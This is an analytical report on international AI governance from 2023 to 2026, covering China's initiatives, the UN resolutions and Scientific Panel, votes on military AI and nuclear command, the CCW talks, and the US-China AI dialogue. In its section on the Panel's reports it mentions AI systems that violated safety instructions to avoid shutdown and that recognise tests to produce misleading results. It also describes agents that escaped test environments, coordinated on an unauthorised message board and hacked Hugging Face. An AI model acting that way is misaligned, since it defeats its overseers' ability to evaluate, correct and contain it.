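China has also promoted its own programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Much of it also appears in the later Rio statement, including equal rights to develop AI, a leading role for the United Nations and help for developing countries. The initiative is more direct about trade, opposing technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

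It also goes further on safety. China called for AI to remain under human control at all times, for a risk-based testing system, and for joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It asked all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent in developing and using military AI. The BRICS leaders at Rio promised human oversight, but they did not include risk-based testing or terrorist misuse, and excluded military AI.

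The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai less than three weeks after the Rio summit, is more practical. It calls for timely risk assessments, a widely accepted safety framework, and arrangements for sharing threat information and responding to emergencies. Unlike the Seoul ministers' statement, neither Chinese text describes a model that deceives its overseers or copies itself without permission. Even so, China proposed more on safety in its own name than it obtained, or perhaps sought, in BRICS.

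At the same Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Another international body fits poorly with the warning against duplicated efforts that China had just endorsed at Rio. Xi repeated the proposal at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that autumn. The 人民网 abstract of the New Delhi Declaration includes praise for the Shanghai conference but no mention of the organisation, and a government can commend a conference much more easily than it can join a new institution. As Zhang reports, China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the next summit. It can then put the organisation and its safety proposals on the agenda, although India or any other member could keep them out of the declaration.

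## The United Nations resolutions on civilian AI

The BRICS leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Between March 2024 and August 2025, its General Assembly adopted three resolutions on AI and a broader agreement on digital policy, each without a vote on the final text. The United States led one of the resolutions and China led another. All four texts cover only non-military AI, and none mentions catastrophic harm or systems that escape human control.

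### The American resolution, March 2024

The United States and 54 other governments initially sponsored resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). These first sponsors included Brazil, South Africa and the UAE but not India, Russia or China, which joined later. When the Assembly adopted the text on 21 March, the United States had the backing of more than 120 other states, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

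Most of the dangers appear in one paragraph of the preamble. Members recognised that improper or malicious design and use of AI could hold back the UN's development goals for 2030, widen digital divides, reinforce bias, lead to discrimination, undermine reliable information and violate privacy. The list ends with a greater "potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". Like the Bletchley signatories, members accepted that harm could come from accidents as well as malice, but they did not say how severe that harm could be. In the operative part, they added possible harm to workers. Together, these dangers cover four of the ten recurring risks: disinformation, discrimination and privacy, jobs, and unequal access.

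The Assembly's strongest request was that all members "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. Each government judges its own compliance, so the request is easy to accept. Still, it goes further than the summit declarations, whose signatories never asked one another to stop using any AI system.

The Assembly also encouraged testing before release, ways for users and outsiders to report incidents, labels on AI-made content, and human oversight. Its example of oversight was the review of automated decisions, which would help someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm but has little to do with a system that resists being switched off.

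The American representative used graver language than the resolution. When she introduced it, she noted "the many existential challenges" of AI, in the words of the meeting record, and said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us" (United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*). The United States had also endorsed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley less than five months earlier. It probably left such language out of the resolution because it wanted a text about development that all member states could accept, and it had consulted over 120 countries on the wording.

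### The Chinese resolution, July 2024

China's resolution, 78/311, is about capacity-building, which means helping developing countries get the skills, infrastructure and money to use and build AI. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports more than 140 co-sponsors, and the United States was one of them.

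The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) covers risk in less detail than the American resolution of March. Members recognised, in hedged terms, that improper or malicious use "could pose potential risks and challenges". They did not repeat the earlier list of harms, although they reaffirmed the American resolution as a whole and asked for measures against racism and algorithmic bias. They were firmer about inequality, "noting with concern" that the divides between and within countries were still widening.

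China probably cared most about the call for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) put part of this phrase in its opening sentence. The resolution does not mention American limits on chip exports, but China can cite the phrase against them. Members also noted with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder the development of AI. The United States could accept both passages because it does not regard its export controls as discriminatory or unlawful.

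By co-sponsoring each other's resolutions, the United States and China each gained something they could not have gained alone. The Chinese text repeated most of the American definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including respect for human rights, but omitted the words "privacy preserving". China gained American support for the business clause and for a resolution that presents it as the advocate of poorer countries. Each government could also claim near-universal backing for its resolution without its rival lobbying for abstentions. Neither gave up much, since the resolutions are not binding and leave the details to national policy.

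### The Global Digital Compact and the Scientific Panel

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to the Pact for the Future. Sweden and Zambia led its negotiations, so it had no great-power sponsor. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment over national sovereignty rather than AI, but the Assembly voted to set the amendment aside and then adopted the Pact, including the Compact, without a vote.

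The Compact goes slightly further on risk than the two resolutions. Members recognised that emerging technologies bring new risks for humanity, some not yet fully known, and that people need to oversee the technology. They did not say what the unknown risks might be, but they decided to create a scientific panel to study AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it.

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. The resolution passed on 26 August 2025, by consensus according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any country, who serve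 in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", which must be relevant to policy but not recommend any. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. Its topics include "robust human oversight" of AI systems, but the resolution does not name a danger that oversight should prevent.

The exclusion of military AI widened during the negotiations. In the second revision of the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), negotiators merely described the Compact as an agreement about the non-military domain. In the third revision they applied the limit to the resolution itself, and in the fourth they extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The final text kept that wording. The Panel can therefore study whether a commercial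 model might help a terrorist or escape its operators' control, but not whether an army should let AI choose targets. The Assembly addresses weapons and nuclear command in separate resolutions.

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass. A month later, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, who include two Americans, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel had not yet published anything, so the United States was objecting to the institution rather than to its view of the risks.

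### Agreement on access, and on asking about risk

These resolutions are much better evidence of agreement about access and capacity than about danger. In both 2024 resolutions, the General Assembly first "resolves" to bridge the digital divides, and most of the requests that follow concern finance, training or technology. The general warnings about misuse are in the preambles, after the weaker verb "recognising". This order of priorities is reasonable for most UN members, which have no frontier AI developers.

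Adoption without a vote is also weaker evidence of agreement than a signature. A government that dislikes a phrase can stay silent because the text is harmless, or because objecting would annoy a sponsor it depends on. The co-sponsors did more than stay silent, but the two resolutions they backed were about development. Because the sponsors chose unanimity over a vote, the record does not show how many governments would have backed a sentence on catastrophic risk.

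The Panel's mandate is the best evidence that governments share a concern about severe risks. No government demanded a vote on creating a body to report on risks every year, and the body's members could be expected to raise the most severe ones. Governments agreed to receive these reports, but they did not agree in advance on what the reports would conclude.

### What the Panel has published

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) states that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Two examples are misuse and loss of control. AI may give private actors with little expertise new ways to do harm, in fields including cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Panel also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking",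 and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

The Panel cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also reported that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results. That would weaken evaluation, the main method that the G7, the Seoul companies and the safety institutes rely on, because a model that behaves well only under test can pass and still be unsafe.

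The executive summary gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or when it might come. The report expresses a "broad consensus", and members need not agree with every point. But the members include two scientists from China, one each from Russia, India, Brazil and Iran, and the two Americans. Experts from rival countries can evidently put their names to a warning about catastrophe and loss of control that their governments have left out of every resolution.

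Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, so the two reports are less independent of each other than they look. In a United Nations press release (2026), he went further than the summary, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "on its own or due to malicious users". The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

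In September 2026 the Panel followed up with a shorter brief on AI agents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises one of its cases, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody died and people evidently regained control, so this was far from a catastrophe, but it is close to what the Seoul ministers meant by models that evade human oversight.

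### The Geneva Dialogue

The Panel released its first report days before the first full Global Dialogue, which was scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Under resolution 79/325, the formal product of each Dialogue is a summary by its two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The United States and China do not have to approve it. The meeting could therefore give governments a common scientific briefing and a record of their views, but its rules did not provide for a declaration on risk.

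The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will be harder because its Co-Chairs have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Rivals that want loss of control included or excluded will have to say so. The Assembly can then decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact in its 2027–28 session.

### The Security Council, September 2026

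The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality.

On 23 September France, then president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. The meeting was a briefing, at which speakers make statements rather than negotiate a joint text.

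The company heads gave warnings as stark as the scientists'. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying "We could lose control of the future to AI". According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to check what frontier models can do. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and fast reporting of incidents. The three threats Bengio named were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to follow any rules but might also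 gain from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, so their warnings are not disinterested evidence.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the companies were right. He said the UK would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for international regulation.

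The United States disagreed about the remedy. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz quote him. He offered allies and partners a share in the benefits instead. He objected to international bodies managing the problem, which did not require him to deny that control might fail.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a global framework, with the UN as the main channel. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of his speech, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's "endogenous and derivative" risks, roughly those that arise from the technology itself and those that follow from its use. The first category could include loss of control, though the phrase does not appear in the summary. Fu was more specific about terrorists,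 extremists and criminal gangs misusing AI, and about humans keeping the final decision when armies use it. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, and said that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, now existed in Shanghai and was open to new members.

Russia objected to the meeting itself. RAPSI (2026), a Russian legal news agency, reports that deputy ambassador Alexander Repkin thought both that Western members would use the Council to protect their lead in AI and that Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats there. He called it counterproductive to look at AI only in terms of risk. But he accepted that AI carries risks and that human control, including intervening in time and deactivating systems, is the main way to reduce them. He added that states decide the exact form of that control for themselves.

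Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. The Council's evidence suggests that the three powers agree more on the dangers than on who should deal with them. In these accounts, none of them dismissed the need for some human control, but none called AI a catastrophic risk. Britain and France were much more willing to repeat the companies' warnings.

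### The Russian draft, November 2026

The consensus on civilian AI broke down two months later over a text that was not about catastrophe. In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026).

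Much of the draft is familiar. It supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, as RAPSI reports, and excludes military uses. Kommersant quotes a clause saying that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. This clause matches the American resolution of 2024 almost word for word. The draft also warns against letting a few states and corporations monopolise AI, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026).

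The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. EconoTimes says the dispute is about the UN's role in AI discussions, while Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western states wanted to delay decisions on sharing technology. The EU had backed the Panel that the draft supports, so the draft's sponsor and its clauses on control of the technology probably mattered more than any disagreement about risk. The full Assembly is due to vote in December, and the result is likely to be similar to the committee's because all 193 members can vote in both.

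## The United Nations votes on military AI

The UN's texts on civilian AI leave out military use, which the General Assembly handles through its First Committee, on disarmament. The committee usually records how each government votes. In 2025 it did so for 49 of its 63 drafts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). These records make disagreement over military AI much easier to count. The votes don't follow the blocs, as the United States and Russia now vote against the same texts, and both the G7 and BRICS have split.

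### Autonomous weapons

On 22 December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany voted in favour. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against, and China and Israel were among those that abstained.

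Russia objected to the forum. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Russia complained that the text would undermine what states had created under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty negotiated in Geneva that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. India also wanted the subject to stay in Geneva. The forum matters because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so Russia can block a proposal in Geneva that it can only vote against in New York.

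The second resolution passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged informal talks in New York for 2025, as Klare reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. India switched from opposing to abstaining, and China and Israel abstained again. The United States again voted in favour.

The third resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Israel joined the opponents, and the other votes against came from Russia, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea. China abstained for the third year running. The other six abstainers were Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Poland, the only EU member among them. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, links the change in American voting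 that year to the president's re-election.

Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the 2025 resolution's concern about an arms race, humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of these weapons to non-state groups. Most of these dangers come from how armed forces would use the weapons, and the passage does not describe a weapon that its own side cannot stop. The resolution also asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", which governments opposed to a treaty had an obvious reason to resist.

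In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has therefore stayed at roughly the same level for four years, whether or not the United States voted in favour.

### Military AI in general

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a broader resolution, 79/239, on AI in the military domain. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Members affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Russia and North Korea voted against it, while the United States and China voted in favour.

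The successor resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, also with 5 abstentions. It mainly arranged a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in 2026, which Vestner and Cleobury describe in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) as a new forum for international norms. Although the resolution asked for little, the United States changed its vote to no, joining Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against it.

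Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's explanation that it feared a first step towards a worldwide system of "centralized control" over an important technology. A three-day meeting could not itself impose such control, so the objection was to where such meetings might lead. Since the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, its 2025 vote is better evidence of the Trump administration's view of the UN than of any new judgement about the dangers of military AI.

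China, by contrast, supported the broad text in 2025. This fits a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, in which China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

### AI in nuclear command

The same day, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, links and procedures leaders use to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders. Mexico was among the sponsors, and the text expresses concern that technical faults in AI could lead to accidental nuclear use, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). Klare writes that some experts also worry that false or corrupted data could "poison" the system and push leaders into a hasty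 launch.

Resolution 80/23 passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Support was 69 per cent of members voting or abstaining, compared with 94 per cent for the broader text on military AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

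The table shows how those nine voted on all three texts. The UN's account lists opponents and abstainers but not supporters, so "For" means that a government is on neither list. A few UN members did not vote, so a government marked "For" may have been one of them.

| Government | Autonomous weapons | Military AI | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members (for–against–abstained) | 164–6–7 | 167–5–5 | 118–9–44 |
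| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| France | For | For | Against |
| United Kingdom | For | For | Against |
| China | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| India | For | For | Abstained |
| Pakistan | For | For | Abstained |

France and Britain accepted UN discussion of autonomous weapons and military AI in general, and opposed it only when the subject was their own nuclear forces.

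At the start of the resolution's operative part, members insist that until the world eliminates nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in November 2024 on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is a much smaller part of the system. A government could keep that promise and still let software sort radar data or suggest targets without close supervision.

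Nuclear-armed states have practical reasons to prefer the narrower promise. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a study of the five nuclear powers with permanent Security Council seats, found that they already use some AI techniques in their nuclear command systems. It also found that they recognise the dangers of going further but are tempted by the possible advantage and afraid of falling behind. A broad demand for oversight could invite questions about equipment that these governments keep secret.

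The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is also about disarmament. Its preamble begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the "only absolute guarantee" against their use. Nuclear-armed governments often reject texts that tie a practical safety measure to giving up the weapons. Some may have accepted the point about AI but voted against the resolution because of its disarmament language, although a recorded vote on the whole text cannot show which parts a government opposed.

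American allies without nuclear weapons also had reason to be cautious, since they rely on another country's nuclear forces for protection. NHK reports that Japan abstained. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from an Indian think tank, describes the result as a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The 44 abstentions complicate that divide, but it explains the votes better than G7 or BRICS membership does.

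### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

Governments have also negotiated on military AI at three summits outside the UN, known as REAIM ("responsible AI in the military domain"). Participants can decline to endorse a summit text without blocking it for others.

The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action for the responsible use of military AI in line with international law. About sixty governments endorsed it, including the United States and China. The organisers did not invite Russia. The Call to Action does not deal with nuclear weapons.

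The second summit took place in Seoul in September 2024, and its Blueprint for Action was more specific. Signatories called for human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. They also wanted to prevent AI from helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. About sixty governments endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain and France. China attended but did not endorse it, much as it had done at the civilian summit in Seoul four months earlier.

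The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons closely follows a promise the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. It covers actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself, so its scope is close to that of resolution 80/23. The resolution's breadth therefore cannot fully explain why the same three governments voted against it. Two other differences probably mattered. At Seoul they described their own practice, whereas the resolution was a demand, mostly from states without nuclear weapons. The resolution also treated human control as a stopgap until disarmament, which the Blueprint did not.

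At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, a set of twenty principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Britain, France and Germany endorsed it. The United States and China did not, though both had accepted a vaguer text three years earlier. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

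### What "meaningful human control" means

Of these talks, only those in Geneva might lead to a treaty that includes the main military powers. In November 2023, the CCW's parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", Human Rights Watch (2024) reports, but expressly left open whether the instrument would be binding. A month earlier, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

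The experts worked from a "rolling text", which their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. One of their longest disputes was over how to word the requirement for human control. The ICRC and many campaigners want binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The term has no agreed definition, but supporters usually mean that the people using a weapon must understand what it will do, be able to limit where, when and against what it operates, and be able to step in if circumstances change.

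The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control", and the choice affects which uses of a weapon are acceptable. Suppose a commander switches on a ship's missile defences, which then fire at anything that approaches fast enough. The commander used judgement in activating the system, but nobody approves each shot. On a strict reading of meaningful human control, this is acceptable only if the commander can predict the system's behaviour and shut it off in time.

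The chair's compromise, set out in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It includes each side's preferred noun and makes the required amount of control depend on the situation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a meeting in early 2026 at which one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any system that did not allow for such control. Others complained that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. An outsider could test those three qualities, so losing them would make a duty of human control harder to check.

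China defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Its position papers since 2018 describe a weapon that nobody can stop once it has started and that can learn to exceed human expectations. This description resembles loss of control more closely than anything in the Assembly's resolutions. But armed forces have little reason to want such a weapon, and a ban limited to it would leave most autonomous weapons legal.

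### The 2026 review conference

Support for negotiations grew as the experts' mandate ran out. According to WILPF (2026), the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, the number of states willing to negotiate from the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 at the March 2026 session, partly because a group of African states joined. By September it was 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 are just over half the CCW's parties, enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

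The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, the chair later told a preparatory meeting (UN Transcripts, 2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Türkiye, which had abstained in New York the year before, told the group that the elements would provide "a solid basis for carrying this work forward". The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

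The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

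On 21 November the conference settled for a two-year mandate under which the experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Secretary-General's 2026 deadline therefore passed without a treaty or a commitment to negotiate one.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes opposing views of the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be half empty. The physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states would just talk for a fourteenth year. Nakamitsu is right that there was some progress, since the previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the two most important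 questions, whether the instrument will bind anyone and whether one government can stop it, are as unsettled as they were in 2023.

### Why the principle does not settle the vote

Russia told the Security Council in September 2026 that human control is the main way to reduce the risks of AI. It has voted against every General Assembly resolution described here on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command. In 2024 the United States agreed with China on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2025 it opposed the resolutions on all three subjects.

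Some of this is less contradictory than it looks. Governments can agree on the phrase "human control" because it leaves open how much control is needed, over which part of a system, and at what moment. Once a text starts to answer these questions, it affects particular weapons and budgets. Governments also care about who sets the rule. Russia prefers a forum where it has a veto, and the Trump administration distrusts international control of AI in any form. A government can hold either position without believing that machines should make the final decision.

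Advocacy groups give a harsher explanation, that the leading military powers want to develop these weapons without restrictions. This is more convincing for autonomous weapons than for nuclear command. A drone that can find its own target keeps working after an enemy has jammed its radio link, so tighter human control is a military disadvantage. A president seems to have little to gain by giving up the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which may be why a promise to keep that decision under human control is the easiest for rivals to make.

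## The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The presidents of the United States and China made that promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Since then, their governments have also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Both sides have reported these points, but most other claims about what they agree on, including an American report of a wider agreement on military AI, come from only one side.

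### Geneva and Lima

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, their governments agreed to hold official talks on AI. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations discussed AI's risks and how to govern it globally, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster. The two sides issued separate accounts rather than a joint text. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second session before Biden left office.

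The two presidents met again in Lima, Peru, that November. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement is stronger because a government could clearly break it, for example by giving software the authority to launch, while it is much harder to tell when a country has stopped being prudent. Neither president offered the other a way to verify either point.

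The Lima promise was also narrow. When the UN General Assembly voted a year later on human control over the whole nuclear command system, the United States opposed the text and China abstained.

### Beijing and New York

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. CCTV News reports that he and Xi had a constructive exchange on AI and agreed that their governments should hold talks on it. Biden and Xi had agreed to roughly the same thing in 2023. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the summit mainly as an economic success.

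The talks began in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led them during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The wording is consistent with the earlier talks in Geneva, which diplomats and national security officials had led, and shows that responsibility for AI talks had moved to the officials who handle tariffs.

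Bessent told CNBC that he hoped the two sides could agree on what the main risks were, and named out-of-control AI agents and non-state actors, including those who operate in cyberspace (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). So a senior member of the Trump administration had put a form of loss of control on the agenda with China. In the same interview, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, rather than the agents, for July's attack on Hugging Face, and said the laboratories could slow down their research whenever they liked. He seems to think that runaway agents are a real problem and that their developers are responsible for it.

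### The Washington texts side by side

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue at their summit in Washington, which ended on 25 September. The White House then published the American list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both lists' passages on AI, which match almost word for word.

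| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Risks named | None | None |
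| Human control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The most visible difference is the name. The Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes the technology sound fake. Four days after the summit, he ordered the federal government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The two presidents had not agreed to discuss "superintelligence" as researchers usually use the word, for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, though an American reader could easily think they had.

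Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new name. China's list, however, uses "AI" throughout. In November, the Chinese account of the next meeting used "super intelligence" to summarize Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" to summarize Xi's, so Beijing was evidently willing to report Trump's term without adopting it.

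The difference between "by" and "in" November is small and may only reflect loose drafting. Under the American wording, "by" November, an earlier session would also have satisfied the agreement.

Neither passage mentions human control, although Xi raised it during the visit. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said AI must develop under human control, and Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The phrase is therefore Xi's own position, and China did not list it among the eight points it said the two sides had agreed on.

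Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, but he still agreed to a channel for incidents, which is useful only if something serious can go wrong. Even a president who doubts that AI threatens humanity might want to know quickly whether an unusual attack on an American network came from the Chinese government or from a Chinese company's faulty agent.

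### What nobody has settled about the channel

The day after the summit, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. This was still unclear nearly two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

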